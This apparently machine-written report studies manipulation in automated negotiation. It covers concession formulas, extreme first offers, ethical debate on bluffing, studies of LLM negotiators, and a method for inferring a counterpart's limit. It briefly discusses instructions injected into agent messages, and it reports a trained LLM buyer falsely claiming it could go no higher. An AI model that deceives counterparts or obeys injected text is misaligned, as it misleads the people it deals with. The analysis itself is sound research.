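# Manipulation Through Offers Alone in Automated Negotiation

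## What a structured offer protocol leaves open to manipulation

Automated negotiation is the branch of computer science that deals with software agents bargaining for a person or a firm over a price, a delivery date or a share of some resource. In the late 1990s, *Negotiation Decision Functions for Autonomous Agents*, by Faratin, Sierra and Jennings, based its model on a British Telecom process for quoting network jobs, in which agents for the sales, design, legal and surveying departments bargained over price, quality and completion time. Those agents exchanged values in fixed slots. Agents built on large language models also bargain in words, including flattery, invented budgets and claims of rival bids that may not exist.

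Under a structured offer protocol, agents exchange only typed moves with fixed fields, such as a price, an acceptance or an exit, and no free text. A buyer's agent cannot lie about a rival bid because the protocol has no field for such a claim. But the agent still chooses which prices to offer, in what order and when. Those choices can lead to a worse deal for a counterpart that draws conclusions from the offers or responds to them by formula.

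### Alternating offers and the zone of agreement

In the basic alternating offers protocol, two parties take turns, and on its turn each accepts the last offer, makes a counter-offer or leaves. Aydoğan, Festen and Hindriks (2017) describe the Stacked Alternating Offers Protocol, a version with the same three moves for more than two parties. The 2015 Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, a contest between negotiation programs, used this version.

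Suppose a buyer agent opens at $50 and will pay at most $100, a seller agent has a cost of $60, and they have ten rounds to agree. The worst terms each would accept, $100 for the buyer and $60 for the seller, are their reservation values, or limits. The zone of possible agreement is the range of terms that both prefer to no deal, here $60 to $100. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, define the available surplus as the width of that zone, so the surplus is $40. At $75, the buyer keeps $25 and the seller $15. Within the zone, every dollar one side gains comes from the other. If ten rounds pass without agreement, the result is an impasse, meaning no deal even though one was possible.

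Manipulation is possible because neither side knows the other's limit. In the economist Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model of alternating offers, both parties know each other's preferences and the cost of delay, and the theory predicts a single settlement that they reach at once. When limits are private, nobody can compute that settlement, and a buyer that opened honestly at $100 would give the seller the whole $40 between their limits. Better rules can't fully solve this problem. Bergemann and colleagues cite a 1983 theorem by Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite that, in general, no trading mechanism can give both sides a reason to report their limits truthfully, force nobody into a losing deal, run without a subsidy and still complete every worthwhile trade. Some shading of offers is therefore part of ordinary bargaining, and any useful definition of manipulation has to allow for it.

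### A message format from 2026

In the preprint *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) propose an alternating-offers format for messages sent over Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google announced in April 2025 for agents that delegate tasks to one another. A2A governs how agents find each other and how messages travel, but it does not cover the terms of a bargain. The proposed format adds three message types.

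| Message type | Required fields | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| offer | task_id, turn, issue_values, deadline_turn | Proposes terms: for each issue, the share between 0 and 1 that would go to the sender |
| accept | task_id, turn, accepted_offer_ref | Closes the deal on the terms of the offer it refers to |
| reject_and_exit | task_id, turn, reason_code | Ends the talks without a deal |

Because offers are expressed as shares, both sides must agree on a price scale beforehand. On a scale from $0 to $200, the buyer's opening offer of $50 gives the buyer a share of 0.75, and a seller's ask of $110 gives the seller a share of 0.55.

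Four rules go with the fields. Two are routine and require that turn numbers rise by one and that the deadline stay where the parties set it at the start. The other two would misfire on normal bargaining if a programmer coded them as written. One requires the shares in the two sides' latest proposals to add up to no more than 1. But two sides that disagree always claim more than the whole between them (0.75 plus 0.55 makes 1.30), so the checker would reject the seller's first reply. The other bars an agent from offering itself a strictly worse deal two turns in a row unless it gives a reason code. A buyer that concedes by going from $50 to $55 to $60 would need a reason code, while a buyer that stays at $50 would not. Albayaydh and Zhao meant this rule as a guard against confused agents, but read literally, it puts a small extra burden on agents that concede.

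They also tested the format with two small Llama models, using 30 runs per condition. A program between the two agents checked each message, sent back any that broke a hard rule, and flagged those that were only suspicious. Every negotiation under the schema ended in a deal, compared with 90 and 93 per cent for unstructured talk (the 90 rises to about 97 if two agreements that the parser missed are counted). The schema makes agents modestly more reliable. No condition set an agent against one built to exploit it, so the trials did not test manipulation.

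The environment that Bergemann and colleagues built has separate tools for making an offer, answering one, waiting and quitting, and another for free-text messages, which agents can use to persuade, hint at flexibility and draw out information. A pure offer protocol removes the message tool, so agents cannot use text to persuade or to make false claims, such as a seller's claim that another customer is waiting. It also removes an ambiguity found in open dialogue, where a price may be a binding offer, a hypothetical or a remark about the market, and software cannot reliably tell which. Bergemann and colleagues found this ambiguity crippling for measurement.

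The third loss is the injected instruction, a sentence planted in a message in the hope that the receiving language model will obey it. *LLM-X* (Lorenzoni, Alencar and Cowan, 2026), which presents a typed message exchange for personal assistants, states that checking messages against a schema mitigates such attacks. Its experiments did not test this, since the agents were small Python programs with no language model to attack. The claim is still plausible, but how far it holds depends on the fields. A price that must be a number cannot contain a sentence, but the reason code in the table could, because the schema does not list the permitted codes.

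### The channels that remain

Even with every field locked down, an agent has five ways to affect its counterpart:

- The amount. A first offer of $50 gives the seller a number to react to, whether or not it means anything.
- The order of amounts. Offers of $50, $62, $68 and $70 end at the same figure as $50, $50, $50 and $70, but the shrinking steps in the first series suggest a buyer running out of room.
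- The time taken to reply. The A2A format counts turns, so a slow answer uses up none of the allowance, yet the other side can see the delay. Under a deadline in minutes, the delay also eats time that both sides need.
- Refusal. The format has no message for a plain no. An agent that wants to refuse and stay must counter-offer, and the bluntest counter-offer is its own last number again.
- Exit, which costs both sides the deal. An agent cannot announce that it will leave. It can only leave, or behave like an agent that is about to.

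Faratin and colleagues leave the third channel out of their model, where messages arrive without delay, though they note that parties who care about response time can make it one of the issues under negotiation. An offer in their model also binds the sender until a counter-offer arrives. This matters for the ethical discussion later in the report, because the sender cannot disown a binding offer as loose talk.

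### Concession rules

An agent needs some way of choosing its next number. A concession rule is a formula or habit that sets the next offer from the time elapsed, the counterpart's moves, or both. Faratin and colleagues gave the time-based kind a form that later work still uses. An agent has a range, from the terms it would like to its limit, and a function α(t) that fixes how much of the range it has given up by time t:

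α(t) = κ + (1 − κ)·(t/t_max)^(1/β)

Here t_max is the deadline, κ sets where in the range the agent opens, and β sets the shape of the curve. For the buyer with κ = 0, a range from $50 to $100 and ten rounds, this becomes

offer(t) = 50 + 50·(t/10)^(1/β)

The buyer offers $50 at t = 0 and its full $100 at t = 10 whatever β is, but its offers in between depend heavily on β.

| β | Offer in round 5 | Offer in round 9 | First offer above the seller's $60 cost |
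|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (Boulware) | $51.6 | $79.5 | round 8 ($66.4) |
| 1 (linear) | $75 | $95 | round 3 ($65) |
| 2 (conceder) | $85.4 | $97.4 | round 1 ($65.8) |

A Boulware rule, with β below 1, concedes little until the deadline is close and then concedes fast. It is named after Lemuel Boulware, a General Electric executive known for take-it-or-leave-it wage offers. A conceder rule, with β above 1, makes most of its concessions early. *Studying the impact of negotiation environments on negotiation teams' performance* (2016) uses the same labels, which depend on the exponent being 1/β. If the exponent is β itself, high values describe the stubborn agent instead, so β values from different papers are comparable only if their formulas write the exponent the same way. Faratin and colleagues also give an exponential version of the curve, which at low β delays concession even longer.

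The rule also governs acceptance, because an agent in their model accepts an incoming offer when it scores better than the counter-offer the agent is about to send. If the seller asks $75 and never moves, the buyer with β = 0.2 rejects the offer in round 5, when it is about to offer $51.6, and accepts it in round 9, when it is about to offer $79.5. Only the passage of time changes the buyer's decision, so a seller that knows the formula has a reason to wait.

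Other rules respond to the counterpart. Faratin and colleagues describe three versions of tit-for-tat, which answers each concession with one of matching size:

- Relative tit-for-tat copies the counterpart's change in percentage terms, from the last move or from one a set number of steps back.
- Random absolute tit-for-tat copies it in money, then adds or subtracts a small random amount so that two imitators do not lock each other in place.
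- Averaged tit-for-tat works from the counterpart's average percentage change over a window of recent moves.

All three imitation rules stop at the agent's own limit. Suppose the buyer has offered $50 and the seller comes down from $110 to $99. The relative rule multiplies the buyer's offer by 110/99, giving $55.56. The absolute rule, leaving out the random part, adds $11, giving $61. Faratin and colleagues recommend imitation as protection against exploitation, and it does protect against a counterpart that refuses to move. But the seller's drop from $110 to $100 gave up only prices that the buyer would never have paid, and the buyer made a real concession in return.

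An agent can also blend rules. If a time-based rule suggests $75, an imitative one suggests $67, and the first counts three times as much as the second, the agent offers $73. Blending weakens a counterpart's influence through any one rule but does not eliminate it.

### Telling manipulation from hard bargaining

A pattern of offers is manipulative if the sender's gain depends on the counterpart misjudging the sender's limit or following a rule that the sender can trigger. Anything else that one side may find unpleasant, such as patience, a good alternative, or a real unwillingness to pay more, is hard bargaining. The test is whether the sender would still gain if the counterpart knew what the sender was doing.

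In this test, "knowing" has to mean knowing the sender's method, for example that this buyer opens at $50 whatever its limit, or that it always holds at $70 for three rounds. If it meant knowing the buyer's limit of $100, nearly all bargaining would fail the test, because a seller who knew the limit could demand $99. A program that follows a fixed rule cannot learn anything during a negotiation, so for such an agent the test is whether its owner would change the rule once told of the method.

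The first example, a low opening offer, can be ordinary play against one counterpart and manipulation against another. A buyer who would pay $100 opens at $50. A seller that understands such openings treats the $50 as a place to start, asks $110, and bargains. If they settle at $80 because the buyer is as patient as the seller, the buyer's $20 gain passes the test. But if the seller's agent always splits the difference between its own ask and the first offer it receives, opening at $50 brings a price of $80, while opening at $70 would have brought $90. The buyer gains that extra $10 only by exploiting the rule, and would lose it as soon as the seller's owner found out. It is hard to see how a definition based only on the sender's numbers could do better, though this dependence on the counterpart may look like a defect.

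A firm final offer is not manipulative if it is true. If a buyer whose limit really is $70 offers $70 and repeats it until the deadline, telling the seller everything about the buyer's method only makes the offer more convincing. The seller gets $10 of surplus and may resent getting so little, but has not misjudged anything.

A less comfortable case arises when the owner of the $100 buyer writes a $70 cap into the agent's code and cannot lift it during the talks. The agent's final offer is then truly final, even though its owner would pay more. The buyer's gain depends on the seller learning about the cap, so it survives disclosure. By the test, this is hard bargaining, although many sellers would call it something else.

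The protocol's clear failure is the false final offer. The original buyer, free to go to $100, offers $70 three times in a row as though it could go no higher. A seller that believes this sells at $70, giving the buyer $30 of the $40 surplus. A seller that knew of the habit would hold out. Even here, manipulation may account for only part of the buyer's gain. If the seller is in more of a hurry than the buyer, it might have settled at $75 with full knowledge, in which case only $5 of the gain comes from manipulation.

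A true final offer and a false one consist of the same three messages. They differ only in the buyer's limit, which the seller cannot see and no schema includes. A platform that monitors only the messages therefore cannot tell them apart, whatever rules it checks.

### Can an offer deceive?

Some would say that even the false final offer deceives nobody, because an offer is a proposal, and a proposal is neither true nor false. The buyer that offers $70 commits itself to paying that amount and will do so. If the seller concludes that $70 is the most it can get, that is the seller's own inference.

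The philosophical literature on bluffing in business is mainly about spoken bluffs, which should be harder to excuse than bluffs made through offers alone. *Second Thoughts About Bluffing* (Carson, 1993) describes a house seller who would accept $80,000 but tells a buyer that $90,000 is absolutely the lowest price. By the usual definitions this is a lie, because it is a deliberate false statement meant to deceive. Carson argues that those definitions are wrong and that such a bluff is typically not a lie. If he is right, offering to sell for $90,000 without claiming that it is the lowest price should be even easier to excuse.

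Strudler (2023), in *Lying about Reservation Prices in Business Negotiation*, accepts that the bluff is a lie but defends it on the ground that negotiators assume the risk of being lied to. He does not appeal to consent, because nothing suggests that people who enter a negotiation mean to agree to being lied to. Assumption of risk has two conditions: the person exposes himself to the risk knowingly and voluntarily, and it is fair to impose it on him. Strudler's example is Paolo, a puritan who joins a poker game after announcing that he does not consent to anyone lying to him. Strudler thinks the other players may still bluff him, because he knows that poker involves bluffing and it would be unfair to make the whole table change its game for him.

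Strudler also argues that exaggeration is useful. Each side needs some idea of the other's limit, but whichever side discloses its limit first risks letting the other take all the gain from the deal. Exaggeration lets both sides reveal their limits gradually, once it is safe. Strudler gives the example of a Madrid taxi driver who said that ten boxes were far too many for his cab, meaning that moving them would be expensive. Strudler didn't realize that the driver was inviting him to haggle, and rented a car. An opening offer of $50 serves the same purpose for the buyer agent, since it shows interest while protecting the $40.

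Sherwood's *A Lie Is a Lie* rejects five reasons for treating lies in business negotiation as less wrong than lies elsewhere: consent, self-defence, the greater good, duty to a client and practicality. On consent, he argues that if negotiators made their supposed agreement to lies explicit, their talk would lose nearly all its content. Strudler replies with the example of a parlour game whose rules require lying, which people play without confusion. He also points out that someone can agree to hear some lies among many statements without knowing which ones. These replies seem to refute the claim that consent is impossible, though Strudler doubts that it happens often.

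Gregory Dees and Peter Cramton take a middle position. In *Deception and Mutual Trust* (1995), a reply to an earlier article by Strudler, they object to his view that deceiving someone about one's limit is morally benign, and argue that deception is regrettable outside a few recreational settings. Their earlier paper, *Promoting Honesty in Negotiation* (1993), lists the tactics that people commonly think bring success in negotiation. The list includes bluffing, posturing and stage-setting as deceptive tactics, alongside outright misrepresentation. Posturing and stage-setting can deceive without a false statement.

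That last point seems right, and it weakens the defence that an offer asserts nothing. People can communicate by conduct. In Strudler's discussion of consent, a man waves a visitor into his office and thereby agrees to the visit without a word. Three identical offers can convey a limit in the same way. The buyer repeats $70 because sellers tend to read repetition as a limit, and the tactic would be worthless if they did not. Trying to create a false belief and profit from it is deception in the ordinary sense, even when it isn't a lie. But a single low opening offer creates hardly any false belief among traders who all pad their first offers.

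Strudler's two conditions for judging whether such deception is wrong apply fairly well to software. His defense of bluffing excludes naive negotiators, who don't know that people misstate their limits and so can't have accepted the risk. The counterpart in an agent negotiation may be a shopping assistant whose owner has never thought about concession curves and so looks a good deal like Strudler's exception. Strudler also defends a car dealer's bluff partly because the customer can bluff back, which an agent following a fixed formula cannot do.

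The second half of the definition, triggering a rule, fits this debate badly. The tit-for-tat buyer that paid $11 more when a padded ask came down by $11 was not deceived, because it had no belief about the seller's limit. It was more like a vending machine that drops a second can when someone leans on it, and arguments about lying help little in such cases.

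## Extreme first offers

An anchor is a first offer that pulls the final terms towards itself. The seller agent with a cost of $60 may open at $70, $110 or $300, and a structured protocol transmits any of these as a valid move. The effect on the final price depends on how the buyer agent uses the seller's number to choose its own. The buyer may treat the number as evidence about the seller's cost. It may know that the number is poor evidence and still drift towards it when judging what the item is worth. Or it may follow a concession rule that calculates its offers from the seller's moves, without any judgement.

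Higher openings go with higher prices in all of these cases, so a correlation between the two cannot show which case applies. The distinction matters to anyone building an agent because careful reasoning can correct a mistaken inference, and perhaps a bias, but cannot help an agent whose code matches every concession with an equal one.

### The opening as evidence

Sellers with higher costs tend to ask for more, so a buyer can reasonably infer something about a seller's cost from its ask. The more regular sellers are, the more the buyer can infer. If every seller opened at 1.8 times its cost, an ask of $108 would reveal a cost of exactly $60, and the buyer could offer $61. If opening asks varied from 1.2 to 2 times cost, the same $108 would fit any cost from $54 to $90. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test environment for language-model negotiators, randomises how harsh its scripted counterparts'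 first offers are for this reason. The counterparts set their first price relative to their limit, so with a fixed formula an agent could work out the limit from the price.

A seller can exploit a buyer that infers the seller's cost from its opening offer. If the buyer believes that sellers open at 1.8 times their cost, a seller with a cost of $60 can open at $144 and make the buyer infer a cost of $80. The buyer now thinks that the zone of agreement starts at $80, so offering $85, which would otherwise look generous, seems barely enough to get a deal. This is manipulation in the sense already defined, because the seller's gain disappears once the buyer learns that the seller pads its openings.

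Paying attention to an opening price can still be reasonable. Orr and Guthrie, in *Anchoring, Information, Expertise, and Negotiation*, point out that house buyers usually do well to rely on a list price, since it often conveys something about the market value. Relying on the price becomes a problem when buyers give it too much weight or when it has no bearing on the value.

### The opening as a bias

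People's estimates also move towards numbers that carry no information. In the best-known demonstration, which Orr and Guthrie describe, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They asked participants whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked for an estimate. Participants who saw 10 guessed 25 per cent on average, and those who saw 65 guessed 45 per cent. The effect also appears among professionals. Auditors who had first considered whether management fraud occurred in more than 10 of every 1,000 companies put the rate at 16.5 per 1,000, while those who had considered a figure of 200 put it at 43.1.

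Psychologists disagree about why this happens. On one account, people start from the anchor, adjust, and stop too early. On another, which Orr and Guthrie call the most widely accepted, considering whether a number could be right brings to mind facts that fit it, and those facts then influence the judgement. To test whether the number alone was enough, Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler asked people whether the Brandenburg Gate was taller or shorter than 150 metres, then asked some for its height and others for its width. The anchor moved the height estimates far more, so the effect depends on what the number measures. On the second account, a buyer who sees an asking price of $140 starts thinking of reasons why the item might be worth that much.

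An agent that runs a formula has no estimate of worth to distort, so this kind of anchoring concerns people and language models.

### Meeting in the middle

For the formula-driven agent, the effect of an anchor is a matter of algebra. The buyer opens at $50 and the seller at some price A. Each time the seller comes down a dollar, the buyer goes up a dollar. After the seller has given up x dollars, it asks A − x and the buyer offers 50 + x. The two numbers meet when x = (A − 50)/2, so

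price = (A + 50)/2

An opening of $110 leads to a price of $80, an opening of $140 to $95, and an opening of $150 to $100. Each extra dollar in the opening raises the price by 50 cents until the price reaches the buyer's limit. The formula doesn't include the seller's cost, so a seller with a cost of $60 and a seller with a cost of $75 get the same price if they open at the same number. With an opening of $150, the seller whose cost is $60 takes the whole $40 surplus.

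An extreme first offer has less effect on the price when the other side matches concessions less than dollar for dollar. Suppose the buyer opens at $50, the seller opens at A dollars, and the buyer gives up m dollars for each dollar the seller gives up. They meet at (50 + mA)/(1 + m), so each extra dollar in the seller's opening raises the price by m/(1 + m), or about 33 cents when m = 0.5. If the buyer instead matches concessions in percentage terms, as in the relative tit-for-tat of Faratin and colleagues, the product of the two current offers stays constant and they meet at the square root of 50 × A.

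| Seller's opening | Buyer matches dollar for dollar | Buyer matches 50 cents per dollar | Buyer matches percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| $110 | $80 | $70 | $74.20 |
| $140 | $95 | $80 | $83.70 |
| $150 | $100 | $83.30 | $86.60 |
| $200 | stops at its $100 limit | $100 | $100 |

A less responsive rule is thus a partial defence, but a buyer that barely moves relies on the other side to make most of the concessions, and ten rounds may be too few for that.

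The buyer can use the same tactic by opening low, and when both sides exaggerate equally, the effects on the price cancel out. Openings of $20 and $140 lead to $80, as $50 and $110 do, but each side has to concede $60 instead of $30. If each side concedes $10 a round, that takes six rounds instead of three.

### How people respond to extreme openings

Human bargainers come close to following a formula. In *Sequential Bargaining in the Field*, Backus, Blake and colleagues (2020) studied bargaining over more than 25 million listings on eBay's Best Offer feature, where a seller posts a price and a buyer can reply with a lower offer. Traders preferred to make and accept offers halfway between the two most recent ones. They also tended to answer concessions with concessions. Standard theories of bargaining predict neither habit.

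When both sides split the difference, the posted price works as an anchor, and a seller who posts $10 more can hope to get about $5 more. Estimates of that figure from the eBay data call for caution, because sellers with better goods also post higher prices. Splitting the difference is also easier to exploit than matching concessions dollar for dollar. If a buyer starts at $50 and keeps moving halfway toward a seller who holds at $100, the buyer's next offers are $75, $87.50 and $93.75, even though the seller has conceded nothing.

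Experiments are better at establishing cause and effect because the researcher can choose the opening offer. Orr and Guthrie were the first to try pooling them, in the mid-2000s. They concluded that anchors strongly affect negotiated outcomes, and that information about the item's value and experience in negotiating each reduce the effect somewhat but don't remove it. Their pool had only 19 effects and mixed first offers with other kinds of starting numbers.

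In 2025, Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues published a much larger synthesis, *The power and peril of first offers in negotiations*, which combined 374 effects from 90 studies with 16,334 participants. They report most results as g, the difference between two groups measured in standard deviations.

| Comparison | Outcome | g | Effects pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making the first offer or waiting | value of the agreement | 0.42 | 80 |
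| Ambitious or moderate first offer | value of the agreement | 1.14 | 187 |
| Ambitious or moderate first offer | deals reached | −0.42 | 13 |
| Ambitious or moderate first offer | how the recipient feels about the negotiation | −0.40 | 41 |

An effect of 1.14 is very large for this kind of research, but it covers only talks that ended in a deal. Petrowsky and colleagues warn that earlier work has often left out impasses, which can make first offers look better than they are. The estimate for impasses is based on just 13 effects. By the usual conversion, it corresponds to roughly double the odds of an impasse, for instance a rise from 10 to 19 per cent of negotiations.

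Whether that risk is worth taking depends on the size of the gain. Against the buyer that matches dollar for dollar, the seller's profit is $20 if it opens at $110 and $35 if it opens at $140. The higher opening is the better bet unless it destroys more than three in seven of the deals that the lower one would have closed. Doubled odds of failure would destroy far fewer than that, so a seller who will never meet the buyer again has reason to take the risk. A supplier who wants to sell to the same buyer again has more to lose, since buyers who receive ambitious offers like the experience less. *Startup Contracting and Entrepreneur-Investor Bargaining (Long Version)* (2026) found the same trade-off in an experiment on dividing shares in a company. More aggressive openings went with more disagreement, but also with better terms when the players did agree.

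Petrowsky and colleagues also ran two experiments, with 2,121 participants, to find out why first offers have these effects. The anchor influenced counter-offers by bringing certain facts to mind, and it caused impasses and bad feeling by making recipients angry. Both the benefits and the harms shrank as negotiations grew more complex, with more issues and priorities that were harder to read. This should worry designers of structured protocols, because bargaining over a single price, with one number per message, is the simplest kind of negotiation.

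### Language-model agents that also talk

*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Aghazada et al., 2026) reports a small test that comes close to the algebra because it changed the anchor directly. A seller agent offered a camera at an initial price of either $550 or $520, and three older Gemini models played the buyer. The extra $30 raised the average final price by $12.50 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, $14.80 for Gemini 1.0 Pro and $5.40 for Gemini 1.5 Flash, or 42, 49 and 18 cents per extra dollar in the opening price. The first two buyers behaved almost like a rule that meets the seller halfway, though nobody had given them one. The agents also exchanged text, so the arguments that accompanied the higher price may account for part of the difference.

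In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) introduced the anchor by prompting the seller to open above its target price, without naming a figure. Buyer and seller then haggled in free text over 161 Craigslist items, twice each, for 322 negotiations per condition. The researchers scored the deals on a scale where 1 means the seller got its target price and 0 means it got the lowest price they considered acceptable for it. GPT-4o sellers scored 0.61 without the instruction and 0.98 with it. Llama 3 sellers went from 0.15 to 0.78, and GPT-4 and Qwen2.5 also gained significantly.

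The first number probably doesn't account for all of these gains. In one sale that Takenami and colleagues present as typical, the seller's opening rose from $2,550 to $2,750, and the final price rose from $2,150 to $2,450. The price rose by $300 for a $200 increase in the opening, whereas a rule that meets halfway would have raised it by $100. The instruction to anchor may also have made the seller firmer in later rounds. The buyers had a target price but no hard limit, so nothing stopped them from following the anchor upwards. The buyer with a $100 limit in its code can lose at most its whole surplus to an anchor.

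In another condition, the researchers told the buyer about the seller's tactic. They also tried two reasoning models, o1 and QwQ, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. The table gives the buyer's loss compared with talks without an anchor, on the same kind of scale.

| Buyer model | Loss when unaware of the tactic | Loss when told of the tactic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.38 | 0.32 |
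| o1 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| QwQ | 0.26 | 0.00 |

Takenami and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are less prone to anchoring, but their results only partly support this. QwQ resisted anchoring better than Qwen2.5, the model it was built on, in both conditions, and a warning removed the effect. But o1 did better than GPT-4o only after being told what the seller was doing. All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the effect sizes may not hold for current ones.

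The warned GPT-4o buyers also show a weakness in the disclosure test for manipulation. They knew the method and still lost nearly as much as unwarned buyers, so the tactic would count as hard bargaining under the test. It would be strange to call a tactic fair because its targets cannot resist it, so targets must count as knowing about a tactic only if they can act on that knowledge.

Newer models show a similar pattern, though the evidence is weaker. In *The Illusion of Rationality*, Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025) had Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro each play 100 games against themselves in NegotiationArena, a set of bargaining games in natural language. The seller always made the first offer. Its cost was between 20 and 40, and the buyer's valuation was between 60 and 80. The rank correlation between the first offer and the final price, each expressed as a position within the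 zone of agreement, was 0.78 for Claude and 0.91 for Gemini, and final prices were close to the first offers.

Nobody set the openings independently in these games, and scaling prices to the zone can itself produce a correlation between the opening and the final price. Ríos and colleagues found that the sellers' first offers clustered on round numbers, especially 50, whatever the cost. Suppose a seller asks 50 and sells at 45 in every game. With a cost of 20 and a buyer's valuation of 60, those prices sit at 0.75 and 0.63 of the zone. With a cost of 40 and the same buyer, they sit at 0.50 and 0.25. Both figures fall even though neither price changed, so part of the reported correlation may reflect the costs and valuations drawn for each game. The clustering also means that a seller's opening reveals little about its limit.

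### Who opens, and what the opening reveals

The largest of these studies shows how much of an apparent anchoring effect can be a response to evidence. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargain over a supply contract, which fixes a quantity and a total payment. Each model played both sides. The seller's cost was 30 a unit and the shop price was 60. Only the buyer knew whether demand would average 80 units or 40. The buyer opened in 1,080 negotiations and the seller in another 1,080. Each negotiation lasted at most ten rounds, and the agents could send messages with their offers.

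The correlation between the first payment proposed and the final payment was 0.862 when buyers opened and 0.381 when sellers opened. Most of this gap comes from pooling two kinds of buyer, not from buyers anchoring more strongly than sellers. Buyers that expected high demand opened by asking for about 78 units, and buyers that expected low demand asked for about 42. The typical price per unit was 40 for both, so the larger orders came with larger payments at the start and at the end. Sellers that opened did not know which kind of buyer they faced. They proposed about 60 units on average, and the final contract then moved up or down according to the buyer's demand.

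The correlations change when high-demand and low-demand buyers are analyzed separately. For high-demand buyers, the payment correlation was 0.687 when the buyer opened and 0.725 when the seller did. For low-demand buyers, it was 0.628 and 0.478. Sellers' openings therefore anchored payments about as well as buyers' openings when demand was high, but less well when it was low. Separating the groups made a larger difference for quantity, where the buyer-first correlation fell from 0.911 to 0.349 and 0.310. The high combined correlation arose mostly because buyers' opening offers revealed their demand.

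Opening first also brought no clear advantage. Buyers took 54.1 per cent of the surplus when they opened and 52.8 per cent when they did not. How much the first offer demands may matter more. When the strongest models of the three companies faced each other, Gemini 3 Pro claimed between 82 and 92 per cent of the surplus in its first offer. It ended with 66.7 per cent as a buyer and 47.9 per cent as a seller, the best result in each role. Against a copy of itself, the Gemini buyer got only 53.9 per cent, as one would expect if equally extreme first offers cancel out. But Gemini also made more disciplined concessions than its rivals, and Liang and Xu treat the link between its openings and its results as descriptive.

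A rerun of the main design allowed only numeric offers. The split of the surplus between buyer and seller stayed nearly the same overall, but it shifted toward the buyer for some models and toward the seller for others. The rerun compared agreement, speed, efficiency and shares, so it doesn't show whether opening offers affect the outcome as strongly without words.

Extreme first offers may work differently when negotiators can exchange only numbers. In one negotiation from *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a trained buyer with a budget of $56 faced a seller with a cost of $23.24. The buyer had opened low and reached $25, while the seller was asking $35. The buyer then offered the midpoint, $30, and falsely said it could go no higher. The seller accepted. A structured protocol would have allowed both bids but not the lie, and the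 transcript doesn't show whether the seller would have accepted $30 without it. Removing language also changes the first offers. *LLM Rationalis?* found that language-model buyers limited to numbers all opened at the very bottom of the zone of possible agreement.

### When an extreme opening fails

An opening offer can be too high to help the seller. Against the buyer that matches concessions dollar for dollar, any opening above $150 pushes the midpoint past the buyer's $100 limit, and the buyer stops at $100. A seller that opens at $190 and comes down $10 a round reaches $100 only in the ninth round, while one that opens at $150 gets the same price in the fifth. A seller that opens at $300 and keeps the same pace is still asking $200 when the ten rounds run out, and both sides lose a deal worth $40. It could drop to $100 at the last moment, but the deal would then depend on the buyer still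 being there.

The buyer may have left because the ask led it to overestimate the seller's cost. A buyer that expects sellers to open at 1.8 times cost takes an ask of $190 to mean a cost of about $106, which is more than it can pay. It sees no zone of agreement, so leaving is sensible. In a structured protocol, the seller can correct this impression only by making a much lower offer, if its turn comes before the buyer leaves.

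People may also walk away because an ask far outside what they expected makes them angry. In the experiments of Petrowsky and colleagues, anger drove the impasses. A buyer that runs a formula doesn't get angry and will keep negotiating until its deadline, however absurd the asks, so extreme anchors are safer to use against simple agents than against people.

Opening first can also backfire when the offer is too modest, which Petrowsky and colleagues call mis-anchoring. If the seller in the running example opens at $90 because it underestimates the buyer, a matching buyer settles at $70, and the seller never learns that $100 was available. This may have happened in the camera sales of Oh and colleagues. When the buyer made the first offer, the average price fell for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 1.0 Pro, but Gemini 1.5 Flash paid $485.60, more than it paid when the seller opened at either price.

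Language-model agents have so far seldom walked away from an extreme first offer. All 1,440 negotiations that Liang and Xu ran between rival companies' models ended in a deal, including those in which Gemini opened by claiming most of the surplus. But in their setup a party that left got nothing, so accepting a poor deal was always better than leaving. A buyer with another seller offering $85 has no reason to tolerate an opening of $150, and under the same matching rule it should stop raising its offer at $85.

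## Probing a counterpart to learn its limit and concession curve

A seller that opens at $150 is guessing what the buyer can pay. It can make a better estimate after a few of the buyer's offers, because an agent that follows a concession rule reveals part of that rule with each offer. Researchers call an agent's estimate of its counterpart's limit, preferences, deadline or concession rule an opponent model. *The current state of automated negotiation theory* (Vente, Kimmig and colleagues, 2020) describes how an agent can use such a model to look for the terms it likes best among those the other side would accept, demand more from a counterpart that concedes easily, and judge whether stalling will work. The paper also repeats a warning that users want their own agent to be predictable, but a counterpart that can predict the agent can exploit it.

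### Recovering a rule from three offers

Suppose the buyer with a $100 limit follows the time-based rule with β = 0.5, a mild Boulware. Its offers are

offer(t) = 50 + 50·(t/10)²

It opens at $50, offers $58 in round 4 and $82 in round 8. The seller sees these three numbers, knows that the deadline is round 10, and assumes that the buyer uses this kind of formula. It can work backwards:

1. By round 4 the buyer has moved $8 from its opening, and by round 8 it has moved $32. The ratio is 4.
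2. Twice as much time has passed by round 8 as by round 4. Doubling the time multiplied the movement by 4, which is 2², so the exponent is 2 and β is 0.5.
3. In round 4 the buyer had used 0.4 of its time and therefore 0.4² = 0.16 of its room to concede. If $8 is 16 per cent of the room, the room is 8/0.16 = $50, and the limit is $100.

In general, if the buyer has moved m₁ dollars from its opening by time t₁ and m₂ dollars by time t₂,

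1/β = ln(m₂/m₁) / ln(t₂/t₁)

limit = opening + m₁·(t_max/t₁)^(1/β)

The parameter κ drops out because the opening offer already reflects it. The seller also doesn't have to wait until round 8. The same buyer offers $52 in round 2, and the seller can calculate the same answer from the $52 and $58 offers with six rounds left, leaving plenty of time to act on it.

### Noise, changing rules and unknown deadlines

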